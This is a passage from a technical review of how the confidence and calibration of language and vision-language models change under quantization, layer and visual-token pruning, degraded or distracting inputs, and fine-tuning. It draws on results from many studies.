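Both models were about as accurate at 6 bits as at 16, and their confidence hardly changed. Khan and colleagues note that better quantizers, including GPTQ, lose less at 3 and 4 bits, so the bit widths at which these two small models broke down do not apply to other models or methods.

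### A preference for one answer position

Much of the remaining confidence at 4 bits came from a preference for one position in the list of options. Khan and colleagues showed each question in eight orders, so that every option appeared equally often as A, B, C and D. A model whose answers depended only on content would choose each letter 25% of the time. At 16 bits, Qwen3-0.6B already chose D 40% of the time. At 4 bits it chose A 78% of the time, and at 3 bits 87%.

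One question asked which items would be most useful at home during a power failure. The 16-bit model chose "flashlights and extra batteries" in all four rotations of the options. The 4-bit model chose A every time, which was correct in only one rotation. A model with a strong bias toward A gives that letter a high probability on almost any question, so its confidence can stay high even after it has lost much of its understanding of the content.

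The preference also makes accuracy depend on where the right answer is listed. The gap in Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy between the best and worst positions was 28 points at 16 bits and 76 points at 4 bits. A test with most of its right answers listed first could therefore make the 4-bit model look undamaged.

Rounding itself may not be the cause of the position preference. Khan and colleagues replaced the 4-bit rounding errors with random noise of the same strength, and the preference grew in one trial but not in another. At 3 bits, both rounding and noise produced a strong preference in nearly every trial. A model that can no longer use the content of the options may choose by position instead, however it was damaged.

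A drop in the total probability on the four answer letters did not reliably signal a loss of accuracy. As the weights of Qwen3-0.6B became coarser, more of its probability went to tokens that aren't valid answers, a change that rescaling removes from the confidence figure. But in Qwen3-1.7B, the share on the letters fell from 73% to 66% at 8 bits, where accuracy barely changed, and rose to 83% at 4 bits, where accuracy fell. It dropped sharply, to 8%, only at 3 bits.

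### Averaging over option orders

A position preference is easier to remove than most kinds of damage, because the user can move the options. Suppose the model's probability for option *o* in order *k* depends on two things: how well the option fits the question, $c_o$, and how much the model favours the position the option occupies, $s_{k(o)}$. With $Z_k$ for the rescaling,

$$\log p_k(o) = c_o + s_{k(o)} - \log Z_k$$

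In four rotations, every option occupies every position once. The average over the four is then

$$\frac{1}{4}\sum_{k=1}^{4} \log p_k(o) = c_o + \bar{s} - \text{constant}$$

where $\bar{s}$ is the average preference over the four positions. It is the same for every option, so only $c_o$ affects which option comes out on top. Two rotations are not enough, because each option then visits only two of the positions.

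Khan and colleagues mostly averaged the probabilities instead of their logarithms. This doesn't cancel the preference exactly, but the accuracy was almost the same. In the power-failure example, the flashlights averaged 38% and the next option 24%, so the 4-bit model still had some information about the right answer. The table compares a single order with the average of four orders for Qwen3-0.6B.

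| Weights | Accuracy, one → four | Confidence, one → four | ECE, one → four | AUROC, one → four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 0.49 → 0.55 | 0.68 → 0.58 | 0.18 → 0.03 | 0.69 → 0.72 |
| 4-bit | 0.35 → 0.48 | 0.68 → 0.39 | 0.33 → 0.09 | 0.56 → 0.66 |
| 3-bit | 0.25 → 0.26 | 0.77 → 0.31 | 0.51 → 0.05 | 0.50 → 0.52 |

Averaging over four orders recovered most of the accuracy lost at 4 bits but none of the accuracy lost at 3 bits, where little information was left to recover. It improved confidence more than accuracy. Average confidence fell from 0.58 to 0.39 to 0.31 as the weights became coarser, so it reflected the degradation, which confidence from a single order did not. At 3 bits, average confidence still didn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones, but it was low for all of them, which is appropriate for a model that is guessing.

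The same treatment cut the ECE of Qwen3-1.7B at 4 bits from 0.28 to 0.09. Counting how many of the four orders gave the same answer requires only the answers, and it worked about as well for ranking as averaging the probabilities. At 4 bits, this count had an AUROC of 0.65 in the smaller model and 0.78 in the larger.

The method requires four runs of the model for each question and works only for questions with listed options. Using higher precision with fewer runs is often better. Two runs of Qwen3-0.6B at 6 bits required the computer to read 0.78 times as much weight data as one 16-bit run and gave an accuracy of 53.6%. Four runs at 4 bits required 1.06 times as much and gave 47.8%.

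### Which answers change

If a model's stated confidence reflects how strongly it favors its answer, light quantization should mainly change close calls, where its confidence was already low. Evidence from answer probabilities supports this for whole tasks. Wang and Bagci measured the right answer's lead in log-probability over the most likely wrong answer in the intact model. Tasks with a smaller average lead failed earlier in all eight models (correlations of 0.58 to 0.73).

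They explain this with a simple model. If *m* is the lead and damage adds a random disturbance of size *σ*, the answer survives when

$$m + \sigma \xi > 0$$

where *ξ* is a random number. An answer with twice the lead can withstand twice the disturbance.

The lead was a much weaker guide to individual facts. Wang and Bagci tracked which capital cities and science answers the models could still write after compression. The intact model's lead on a fact had a correlation of only 0.09 to 0.13 with the fact's survival. Survival under random damage was a far better predictor, with correlations of 0.58 to 0.71. The lead predicted survival better when the models chose science answers from a list, with correlations of 0.55 to 0.66 across all kinds of damage. Robustness in choosing the right option out of four is apparently different from robustness in writing the answer unprompted.

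Khan and colleagues also found that heavier quantization makes even a model's firm answers less stable. They grouped questions by how clearly the 16-bit model preferred its top option, then counted how often the answer changed when they reordered the options. In the group with the clearest preference, Qwen3-0.6B changed its answer in almost none of the comparisons at 16 bits and in 51% at 4 bits. For Qwen3-1.7B, the figures were 2% and 17%. A model's confidence in an answer before compression is therefore a poor guide to whether to trust that answer afterwards.

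### Why some studies report lower confidence

Singh and Sajjad (2025), in *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, found that models quantized to 4 bits were usually slightly less confident than the originals, which seems to conflict with the results for Qwen3-0.6B. They tested Phi-2, Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and two Qwen2.5 models on five sets of questions with one-word answers, and measured confidence as the highest probability the model gave to any answer. The larger drops included 13% for Llama-2-7B at detecting toxic comments and 10% for Mistral-7B on HellaSwag.

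Comparing confidence with accuracy resolves part of the conflict, because a slight drop in confidence can match the loss of accuracy or fall far short of it. The 4-bit Llama-2-7B lost 14% of its accuracy on the toxic comments, so its confidence there fell about as much as it should have. Qwen3-1.7B also became slightly less confident at 4 bits, but its confidence fell by about one point while its accuracy fell by five or six.

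Calibration showed no common pattern across Singh and Sajjad's models. It tended to improve in Mistral-7B and to stay the same or get worse in the Qwen models, while in Llama-2-7B at 4 bits it improved on some tasks and worsened on others. Most of these models had lost only 1% to 4% of their accuracy, so the results are a weak test of whether confidence falls with accuracy. The same caution applies to Cacioli's finding that the ranking of four subjects by AUROC was the same at 16 bits and at about 5 bits.

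Another part of the conflict comes from measuring the probability of different answers. Proskurina and colleagues reported that GPTQ lowered confidence in the true answer, while Khan and colleagues, and Singh and Sajjad, measured confidence in the chosen one. The two are linked. If *a* is accuracy, $c_R$ the average probability of the true answer when the model chooses it, and $t_W$ its average probability when the model chooses something else, then the average probability of the true answer is

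$$a\,c_R + (1 - a)\,t_W$$

A fall of Δ*a* in accuracy lowers this average by Δ*a*($c_R$ − $t_W$), even if the model's confidence in its choices is unchanged. In Proskurina and colleagues' tests, the chosen ending had a probability of about 97% overall and 95% when it was wrong, so the true ending had at most 5% in those wrong cases. A loss of 3.2 to 3.4 points of accuracy would then be enough to produce the whole 3.1-point fall they found in LLaMA. The probability of the true answer therefore falls largely because the model is right less often.

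Rescaling the probabilities of the four answer letters also affects how well confidence appears to match accuracy. Multiplying Qwen3-0.6B's average confidence by its average total probability on the four letters gives a rough figure for the unscaled probability of the chosen letter: 53% at 16 bits, 39% at 4 bits and 27% at 3 bits. Its accuracies were 49%, 35% and 25%, so without rescaling it would have looked well calibrated throughout. This seems to be luck, because the same calculation for Qwen3-1.7B gives 67%, 75% and 5%, against accuracies of 67%, 62% and 27%. The measurement view is right that a choice like this can create or remove decoupling, but neither rescaled nor unscaled confidence was a dependable signal in both models.

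### Removing attention layers

Pruning whole layers changes a model more abruptly than rounding does. In *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, researchers removed up to 16 of the 32 or 36 attention layers from five models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. They started with the layers whose output was most similar to their input, on the theory that these contribute the least. Most models kept nearly all their accuracy after losing eight layers. Llama-3 8B's score on an easy science test, for example, fell from 82% to 81% with eight layers removed, 78% with 12, and 56% with 16.

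The researchers computed expected calibration error from answer probabilities on eight datasets. They judged that pruning worsened calibration in 31 of the 40 combinations of model and dataset.

| Model | Datasets on which calibration worsened |
|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 8 of 8 |
| Llama-3 8B | 7 of 8 |
| Mistral 7B | 7 of 8 |
| Qwen3 4B | 5 of 8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4 of 8 |

In 30 of the 40 combinations, expected calibration error (ECE) fluctuated in ways that accuracy did not, including every combination that involved judging sentiment. The labels in those tasks are only a word or two long. The researchers suggest that a disturbance to one token therefore greatly affects the probability, while in longer answers such disturbances partly average out.

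The Qwen models' calibration improved on the sentiment tasks, although their answers generally got worse. Removing 16 attention layers cut Qwen3 8B's accuracy from 92% to 84% on one set of film reviews and from 66% to 56% on tweets. According to the researchers, calibration improved because pruning lowered confidence as well as accuracy, which narrowed the gap between them. For example, a hypothetical model with 90% confidence and 75% accuracy has a gap of 15 points. If pruning cuts its confidence to 75% and its accuracy to 68%, the gap shrinks to seven points and ECE improves.

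If that explanation is right, the Qwen models lost confidence as they lost accuracy, as an overseer would want, and ECE alone can't show whether confidence fell. A rising ECE is also ambiguous, because the measure ignores whether confidence is above or below accuracy. The researchers suspect that average confidence also fell in the other models as they removed more layers, so in some of the 31 cases the model may have become underconfident.

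The checking view predicts that removing certain attention layers would disable a model's assessment of its own answers. These results don't test that prediction, because the assessment should affect stated confidence and this study measured only answer probability.

### Direct tests of stated confidence

Of the studies of quantized or pruned text models discussed here, only two measured stated confidence, and both concern quantization. The first, *Quantized Can Still Be Calibrated* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2025), compared Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B with 4-bit versions made with two common tools, GPTQ and bitsandbytes. It measured confidence both as the probability the model gave to "yes" when asked whether an answer was correct, and as the confidence the model stated in an answer after seeing several alternatives.

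They scored each method with the Brier score and with a measure of their own, the *upper bound calibration error*:

$$\Pr(\text{wrong}) \times \overline{\text{conf}}_{\text{wrong}} + \Pr(\text{right}) \times \bigl(1 - \overline{\text{conf}}_{\text{right}}\bigr)$$

where each bar is the average confidence in answers of that kind. Quantization increased the error in 41 of 48 comparisons. For stated confidence alone, it did so in 20 of 24. Most of the changes were small, as the percentage changes in the Brier score for stated confidence show.

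| Model | ARC, bitsandbytes | ARC, GPTQ | CommonsenseQA, bitsandbytes | CommonsenseQA, GPTQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +3.1% | +48.3% | +1.6% | +24.2% |
| Mistral-7B | +1.6% | −1.2% | +2.3% | +0.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.5% | +3.6% | +3.6% | +6.6% |

Only Llama under GPTQ got much worse. The same method left Mistral almost unchanged, so the number of bits alone doesn't determine the effect.

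Both scores penalise a model for failing to separate right answers from wrong ones, as well as for poor calibration, so an increase may come from weaker discrimination. For example, a model that states 60% for every answer and gets 60% right is perfectly calibrated, but its upper bound calibration error is 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48.

The study by Zhong and colleagues also doesn't show whether a quantized model states less confidence when its own answers get worse. Every model rated the same collection of answers, drawn from all the models. The proportion correct was therefore the same for the intact and quantized versions, and any change in the error came from confidence. This is close to the test of the checking view in which an intact model and a damaged copy rate each other's answers. The results suggest that 4-bit quantization usually weakens a model's assessment of answers only slightly.

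Results for Qwen2.5 models of different sizes are less consistent than the main count. On ARC, the upper bound calibration error for stated confidence rose in eight of 12 comparisons and fell in four, including both comparisons for the smallest model (0.5 billion parameters). For the 7-billion-parameter model, the error rose by about 25%, whereas the main results for the same model, dataset and score show changes of less than 2%. The collected answers may have differed between the two sets of results.

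Zhong and colleagues repaired much of the damage without changing the weights. They trained a short sequence of artificial tokens to place before each question, using the quantized model's answers, each labeled right or wrong. This reduced the error in 38 of 48 comparisons. In one set of ARC results, the quantized versions' average stated confidence in wrong answers was about 85% before the training. It fell to 21% in the bitsandbytes version, but only to 74% in the GPTQ version.

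The other direct test is a small part of *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (Tao, Dong and colleagues, 2025), a study of 80 models. The researchers gave Qwen3 models of various sizes a hard multiple-choice test and let them reason briefly before answering. They compared the original models with versions in FP8, an 8-bit format, and AWQ, which usually stores weights in 4 bits. Each model stated its uncertainty as a number, and a second model judged how much doubt the wording of its response conveyed, from phrases such as "probably" or "might". The researchers also computed the probability of the whole response.

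Quantization slightly worsened ECE and AUROC for the hedged wording and for the response probability. The stated numbers became marginally better in small models and worse in larger ones. Most changes were within 5%. The improvement in small models probably means little, because the stated numbers of the smallest Qwen3 models barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones even before quantization.

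Tao and colleagues excluded replies that broke the required format, which could hide some of the damage. For example, after quantization, Ferdous's vision-language model in many cases no longer gave a readable confidence number. Tao's judge also tended to rate replies that ignored the instructions as uncertain. Such replies were often wrong, so this could make hedged wording look like a better sign of error than it was.

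The small changes fit the training view, on which a learned way of expressing confidence survives mild compression. They fit the checking view equally well, because mild compression should also leave the check mostly intact. The two views predict different results only when a model loses a substantial part of its accuracy. Neither study tested models below 4 bits, so neither measured stated confidence at the precision where Khan and colleagues' models were guessing while assigning their answers a probability of 62% to 77%.

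## What happens to confidence when inputs become unfamiliar or poor

A model can lose accuracy without any change to its weights, for example when a photograph is too dark, a prompt contains pages of irrelevant text, or a question concerns something rare in the training data. Whatever the model uses to judge its answers is still intact in these cases, so one might expect its confidence to follow accuracy better than it does after compression.

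Early tests on simpler neural networks suggested that confidence matches accuracy less well as inputs become unfamiliar. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) tested classifiers of images, text and advertising clicks on data that differed more and more from their training data. For images, it used 16 kinds of distortion at five strengths. Confidence was the probability a classifier gave to its chosen answer. As the data moved further from the training data, both accuracy and calibration (how well confidence matches accuracy) got worse for every method tested.

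One of those methods was *temperature scaling*, a standard correction that divides the model's output scores $z_i$ by a constant *T* before converting them to probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A *T* above 1 lowers confidence and a *T* below 1 raises it, while the top answer stays the same. Ovadia and colleagues chose *T* using ordinary data. The corrected classifiers were well calibrated on similar data and on slightly distorted images, but their expected calibration error (ECE) rose sharply with stronger distortion. On shifted advertising data, the corrected probabilities were worse than the uncorrected ones. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained networks generally worked best, and five networks gave most of the benefit, but doing this with large language models would take a lot of compute.

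### Poor photographs

In *Bigger or Cheaper?*, Ferdous ran a similar test on vision-language models. Three versions of Qwen2-VL named the food in 100 photographs, choosing from four options. Ferdous then used software to degrade the photographs in six ways: compression, motion blur, low light, glare, tilting, and shrinking followed by enlarging. Each was applied at three strengths, making 19 conditions with the clean photographs included. The models stated their confidence from 0 to 100. Ferdous also computed answer probability, the plain average of the answer's token probabilities. The table gives averages over the 19 conditions.

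| | 2B, 16-bit | 2B, 4-bit | 7B, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90.4% | 88.8% | 93.5% |
| Replies with a readable confidence number | 99% | 64% | 100% |
| AUROC of stated confidence | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| AUROC of answer probability | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.98 |

Storing the small model's weights in 4 bits lowered its accuracy by 1.6 points but cut the AUROC of its answer probability from 0.95 to 0.80. Part of the drop in AUROC may come from the format of its replies. The 4-bit version often gave only the name of the food, without the requested "Answer:" in front. The model also gives some probability to starting with "Answer", so the first token of the food's name may have a low probability even when the food is right. Kim and Kang's warning about the text that precedes an answer applies here.

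The larger model stated a confidence number every time, but the number was a poor guide to whether its answer was correct. Its AUROC was 0.60 or lower in 8 of the 19 conditions, including all three levels of low light, while the AUROC of the model's answer probability never fell below 0.89. Averages across these conditions are less reliable than they look, because each condition counts equally and accuracy was so high that many contained only a handful of errors.

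Severe low light reduced accuracy the most, to 60% in the 16-bit small model, 59% in the 4-bit one and 80% in the larger one. In a companion study, Ferdous's *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026), severe low light reduced the 16-bit Qwen2-VL-2B's accuracy from 99% on clean photographs to 22%, about the rate for guessing. The model's average stated confidence fell by 2.9 points, to 87%, and its answer probability fell by 5.7 points. Across all 19 conditions, average stated confidence stayed between 87% and 90%.

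The accuracy of SmolVLM, another small model, fell from 97% to 42% in the same low light, while its answer probability fell only from 94% to 84%. It stated a numerical confidence in just one of 15 trial prompts. In this light, answer probability was no longer reliably higher for right answers than for wrong ones in either model.

The same Qwen model, at the same precision and with the same dimming, was 22% accurate in one study and 60% accurate in the other. Ferdous doesn't explain the difference, which is too large to be chance with 100 photographs, so it is uncertain how far accuracy fell. The prompt may have encouraged the nearly constant confidence, since it included a sample reply with "Confidence: 85".

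Larger models have shown the same tendency. *Know What You do Not Know* (Borszukovszki, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro, 2025) measured the stated confidence of three commercial vision-language models on corrupted images. Ferdous identifies them as GPT-4 Vision, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus. The models' estimates of their own uncertainty got worse as the corruption got more severe, and they were overconfident in most of the experiments. Models that declined to answer questions about badly corrupted images were better calibrated. Ferdous's four-choice questions didn't allow models to decline.

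### A threshold set on clean images

An overseer usually has to choose a threshold before knowing what the inputs will be like. In *Bigger or Cheaper?*, Ferdous set a threshold on answer probability so that each 4-bit model would answer on 90% of the clean photographs, then applied the same threshold to the degraded ones.

| Model and condition | Photographs answered | Accuracy on those | Wrong answers let through, as a share of all photographs |
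|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, clean | 90% | 98% | 2% |
| 2B, severe low light | 48% | 88% | 6% |
| 2B, severe glare | 65% | 82% | 12% |
| 7B, clean | 90% | 100% | 0% |
| 7B, severe low light | 39% | 100% | 0% |
| 7B, severe glare | 44% | 100% | 0% |

Under glare, the smaller model handed off more photographs than before but still let through six times as many errors as before. Someone tracking only the number handed off would have thought the rule was working. The larger model let no errors through, but of every 100 dark photographs it handed off 61, including 41 that it had named correctly. Zero errors in about 40 answers is also consistent with a true error rate of around 7%.

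This test measured answer probability. A threshold on stated confidence would have been unlikely to work for the small model, because its average stated confidence barely changed.

Correcting the stated numbers didn't help either. In the companion study, Ferdous applied temperature scaling to the small model's stated confidence, with *T* = 0.5 chosen on clean photographs. For a single stated number *p*, this amounts to

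$$p' = \frac{p^2}{p^2 + (1-p)^2}$$

which turns 90% into about 99%. That is right for clean photographs, where the model was too modest, and ECE there fell from 0.090 to 0.002. In severe low light, the same correction raised ECE from 0.650 to 0.756, because it made a model that was guessing sound almost certain.

### Evidence the model never receives

Vision-language models convert an image into tokens, 576 of them in LLaVA-1.5, and engineers can delete most of these to save computing time. This *visual-token pruning* doesn't change the model's weights. Unlike darkening a photograph, it also leaves no sign in the input that evidence has been removed.

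In *Confidence under Visual Token Pruning*, Tan, Feng and colleagues (2026) asked LLaVA-1.5-7B whether objects were present in photographs, after pruning each image to 64 or 128 tokens. They measured confidence as the rescaled probability of "yes" or "no". In one example, the remaining tokens covered 3% of a large bus, and the model said with 96% confidence that there was no bus. For 4,557 answers, pruning had removed every token that covered the object. The model got 17% of these right, compared with 59% when it had all the tokens, but its average confidence was 82% with pruning and 80% without.

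To confirm the cause, the researchers restored up to eight of the object's tokens in place of others. Accuracy rose from 12.5% to 61.7% under one pruning method and from 5.0% to 64.6% under another. Restoring the same number of tokens from elsewhere in the image made almost no difference.

The model's confident "no" is reasonable in a sense, because the input it received contains no bus. Checking the answer would reveal no error, since the check would have only the same input. The commitment view and the checking view therefore both predict high confidence here, so the result doesn't support one over the other.

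The damage to confidence depended on how the method chose its tokens. FastV and CLS attention keep the tokens that receive the most attention, coverage selection keeps tokens meant to represent the whole image, and CDPruner keeps varied tokens that are relevant to the question. The table gives results with 64 tokens.

| Tokens kept | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE | ECE with the unpruned model's temperature | ECE with a new temperature |
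|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 576 | 87.0% | 0.801 | 0.040 | 0.014 | 0.014 |
| CDPruner | 88.0% | 0.819 | 0.007 | 0.039 | 0.008 |
| Coverage | 85.1% | 0.810 | 0.025 | 0.023 | 0.017 |
| CLS attention | 80.5% | 0.764 | 0.090 | 0.049 | 0.038 |
| FastV | 71.1% | 0.674 | 0.214 | 0.178 | 0.041 |

A temperature chosen before pruning left FastV badly overconfident and worsened the calibration of CDPruner, which had needed no correction. Choosing a new temperature for each pruned model fixed most of the calibration error but did not improve the ranking of answers by confidence, so FastV's AUROC stayed at 0.674. Making the correction also depend on the answer raised it to 0.832. This worked because most of the errors were "no" answers about objects that were present, a pattern that wouldn't occur with open-ended questions.

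Poor ranking also makes a threshold rule use more input tokens. Tan and colleagues had the pruned model answer first, then reran the question with all the tokens when its confidence was low. To keep the expected share of changed answers below 2%, coverage selection needed 36% of the unpruned model's input tokens, while FastV needed 105%.

### Inputs that contradict one another

Evidence can also be present but wrong. In *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark*, Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Parvez (2026) gave ten models a video, a sound recording and a text that all depicted the same thing, such as a barking dog. They then replaced one, two or all three with material about something else. Eight of the models supplied answer probabilities.

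When two of the three inputs were replaced, Gemini 2.5's accuracy fell from 96.5% to 70.5%, while its confidence fell only from 99.7% to 98.5%. Uni-MoE-2's confidence fell the most, by 13 points, while its accuracy fell by 25. When the researchers asked the models to reason step by step, six of the eight models' confidence was at or near 100% however much of the input was wrong. Similarly, Welch and colleagues found that, for images, written reasoning made the final answer predictable whether or not it was right.

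One answer option was that the evidence was insufficient, and a model can rightly be confident in choosing it. Results with all three inputs replaced are therefore hard to interpret, because that option was nearly always correct. With two replaced, human judges thought it was correct for fewer than 2% of the questions, so high confidence in a wrong answer was harder to justify.

### Irrelevant text in the prompt

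*Reasoning Shift* gives the clearest example of stated confidence rising under poor conditions. The researchers placed 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare's plays before difficult mathematics problems. The models usually recognised the plays as irrelevant, but they reasoned for less time and made more mistakes. Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning shrank from about 28,800 tokens to 16,400, and its accuracy fell from 74.5% to 67.8%. For gpt-oss-120b, accuracy fell from 73.8% to 64.0%. Most of the lost reasoning came after the model had found a candidate answer, when it would otherwise have been checking that answer.

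A separate experiment measured Qwen3-32B's stated confidence on easier problems. The researchers varied the irrelevant text placed before the problem, cut the last 64 tokens from a finished piece of reasoning, and inserted a request for a confidence rating. The table gives the share of partial solutions that the model rated "Almost certain", the top of the ten-step scale.

| Prompt under which the model wrote the solution | Rated with no added text | Rated with 128 added tokens | Rated with 16,000 added tokens |
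|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 62.0% | 68.0% | 90.4% |
| With irrelevant text | 41.2% | 48.2% | 85.4% |

The partial solution is identical across each row, so its quality can't explain the increase. In the plain setting, the model was certain 21 points less often of solutions it had written amid irrelevant text than of those it had written without it, perhaps because they contained less checking. With 16,000 added tokens, the difference shrank to five points. Some of the shrinkage is a ceiling effect, since nearly all the ratings were at the top of the scale, but an overseer would still lose the information that the difference provided.

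Almost every rating in the experiment was one of the top two steps of the scale, so the increase is from "Highly likely" to "Almost certain". The study didn't report how accurate Qwen3-32B was under each condition, so the claim that confidence rises as accuracy falls is an inference from combining results on different models and problems.

Telling Gemma 4 31B to check its work again helped it on the difficult problems, especially when the distracting Shakespeare text was removed from the prompt. It scored 68.3% with the text and 71.8% without it.

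Misleading details may be worse than irrelevant ones. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) added red herrings to problems from a graduate economics exam, which lowered scores most on problems the models had rated as easy. This is partly because a model can't lose many marks on problems it was already failing. The ratings measure a problem's difficulty, not confidence in an answer, but reviewing only the problems rated hard would have missed much of the harm.

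### Rare and difficult questions

In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) generated yes-or-no reasoning questions that models were unlikely to have seen in training, and asked five models how confident they were in their answers. All five were overconfident, by between 20 and 60 percentage points on average. When GPT-4o and o1 stated 10 points less confidence, their accuracy was about 25 points lower. At that rate, a model that is right 85% of the time when it states 100% confidence would be right about 60% of the time when it states 90%.

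By contrast, when people answered the same kind of question, their accuracy was about five points lower for each 10-point drop in confidence, and their average confidence (70%) was close to their accuracy (66%).

*Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025) tested six models, including GPT-4o and Mistral 7B, on multiple-choice questions about 37 programming languages. Stated confidence exceeded accuracy by more in rare languages such as COBOL, Prolog and Ceylon than in Python or JavaScript. The study's summary statistics are less convincing than this pattern, because the correlations for languages and for models are identical to the last digit and use the gap between two measures of confidence instead of between confidence and accuracy. For one of those measures, the model picks which of two questions it is surer about, and the results are rescaled to run from 0 to 1. This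 measure can rank questions by confidence, but it can't show that a model is underconfident in Python.

A growing gap on hard questions needs no special explanation. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) discusses the "hard-easy effect", known in people since the 1970s: overconfidence on hard tasks and underconfidence on easy ones. Difficulty changes accuracy directly and confidence only loosely. If *a* is accuracy on a group of questions, *m* the level at which confidence and accuracy agree, and *s* the share of any change in accuracy that confidence follows, then

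$$\text{conf} = m + s(a - m), \qquad \text{conf} - a = (1 - s)(m - a)$$

With *m* at 80% and *s* at 0.3, a model's confidence is 83% when it is right 90% of the time and 71% when it is right half the time. It goes from seven points underconfident to 21 points overconfident, even though *m* and *s* stay the same.

The paper attributes the effect to noise in the relation between confidence and accuracy, but noise alone can't explain the figures for GPT-4o and o1. If stated confidence were the true chance of being right plus random error, a 10-point difference in confidence would correspond to a smaller difference in accuracy, as it did for people. A 25-point difference in accuracy means that the models' stated confidence varies much less than their accuracy. In principle, an overseer can correct for this by rescaling the stated confidence, as long as its relation to accuracy stays the same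 on new inputs.

### A damaged signal or just harder questions

Most of the evidence on stated confidence here is compatible with the milder explanation, that poor inputs make questions harder and confidence doesn't fall enough to match. Overconfidence in rare programming languages and the rise in calibration error on corrupted photographs both fit this explanation. The results from the small Qwen2-VL model can't show whether it is right, because Ferdous found that the model's stated confidence was almost useless for predicting its errors even on clean photographs, so corruption could not make it much less informative.

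Pruned images provide better evidence that confidence can become less reliable for reasons other than difficulty. With 192 image tokens chosen by FastV, LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 81.4% of the questions correctly, and its answer probability had an AUROC of 0.729. With 64 tokens chosen at random, its accuracy was lower, at 79.5%, but its AUROC was higher, at 0.773. If only difficulty mattered, the more accurate version should have been at least as good at ranking right answers above wrong ones. Which evidence is removed also matters, since wrong answers about objects that pruning had removed entirely had an average confidence of 85%, compared with 77% for other wrong answers.

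*Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports a similar result on corrupted images of driving scenes. Under some corruptions, Gemma4-E4B's accuracy changed only moderately, but an uncertainty score called VAUQ became much worse at separating its correct answers from its incorrect ones. Because the study used this score, it doesn't show how confident the model would have said it was.

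The Shakespeare experiment is the strongest evidence that stated confidence can become less reliable when inputs are degraded. The problem and the partial solution stayed the same, so difficulty can't explain why the model became more confident. The result is also evidence against the idea that a model can always check its work properly as long as its weights are intact. But the experiment measured only how confident the model was, not whether it was still more confident in right answers than in wrong ones. A fuller test would start with a model whose stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones well on clean inputs, degrade the inputs, and then compare its confidence in right and wrong answers on equally difficult questions.

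## What happens to confidence after faulty fine-tuning

Fine-tuning, unlike compression or poor inputs, is meant to change what a model writes, which can include how it states its confidence.

Fine-tuning can go wrong in three ways, which affect confidence differently and can occur in the same training run. It can go on too long or repeat material the model has already learned, so that confidence rises with little or no gain in accuracy. It can make the model lose skills it had before. It can also train the model to give wrong or harmful answers, if the training data contains them.

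### Training on what the model already knows

Even correct training data can make a model overconfident. In *Towards Objective Fine-tuning* (2025), Wang, Shi and colleagues sorted the questions in OpenBookQA, a multiple-choice science test, by whether Llama3-8B could already answer them. They then fine-tuned copies of the model on six mixtures of equal size, from all unknown questions to all known ones, and measured the probability each copy gave its answers. Calibration got worse as the share of known questions rose, on OpenBookQA and on other tests, but accuracy showed no such trend.

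When the model trained on known questions, its accuracy levelled off after about 200 steps, but its average confidence kept climbing. When it trained on unknown questions, accuracy and confidence rose together. After 600 steps, the copy trained on known questions had an average confidence above 85% for right and wrong answers alike. Its AUROC was 0.77, compared with 0.85 for the copy trained on unknown questions.

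The training loss helps explain why. If the model gives the correct answer a probability *p*, the loss on that question is −log *p*. Raising *p* from 70% to 99% cuts the loss from 0.36 to 0.01, but it can't improve accuracy, because the model was already choosing the right answer. Xie and colleagues argued that this loss promotes calibration when a model can't tell questions apart. But a model that sees a small training set repeatedly can learn each question individually, and the loss is then lowest when *p* is 100%. The higher confidence carries over to new questions, including those the model gets wrong.

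Deleting the known questions is not a reliable cure. When Wang and colleagues removed a quarter of them, calibration improved on one science test and got worse on OpenBookQA. Their own method, CogCalib, keeps the known questions but adds a penalty for extreme confidence on them:

$$\text{loss} = -\log p + \alpha\, k\, L_{\text{cal}}$$

Here *k* is 1 if −log *p* is below a threshold, a sign that the model already knows the answer, and 0 otherwise. The constant *α* sets the strength of the penalty $L_{\text{cal}}$. In one version, the penalty is label smoothing, which sets the target for the correct answer slightly below 100%. On OpenBookQA, this version cut ECE from 0.112 to 0.025, while accuracy rose from 84.8% to 85.6%. Applying the penalty to every question lowered accuracy.

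Training on known answers can leave a model overconfident before any degradation occurs. The training isn't itself a degradation, since accuracy doesn't fall.

### How far confidence moves during training

*Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) followed a wider range of confidence scores through fine-tuning. It covered 216 configurations: 12 scores for each of six models on translation, reading comprehension and school mathematics. The models ranged from BART, an older and much smaller model, to Qwen2.5-14B. None of the scores was stated confidence. They came from token probabilities, from agreement among sampled outputs, or from both. The study measured how well each score ranked outputs by quality, using the *prediction-rejection ratio*:

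$$\text{PRR} = \frac{A_{\text{score}} - A_{\text{random}}}{A_{\text{best}} - A_{\text{random}}}$$

Each *A* is the area under a curve of the average quality of the remaining outputs as one rejects more of them, starting with those the score ranks lowest. A ratio of 1 means the ranking is perfect, and 0 means it is no better than random.

After fine-tuning, the ratio was lower in 112 configurations (significantly so in 43) and higher in 104 (significantly so in 47). This near-even split is partly an artefact of the study counting a higher ratio as an improvement for every score, even though several scores measure uncertainty and should be low for good outputs. By this count, average token probability improved in 13 of the 18 combinations of model and task, while average token entropy, which carries much the same information in reverse, worsened in the same 13 by almost the same amounts. The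 results show large changes, but they don't establish that fine-tuning was as likely to harm a score as to help it.

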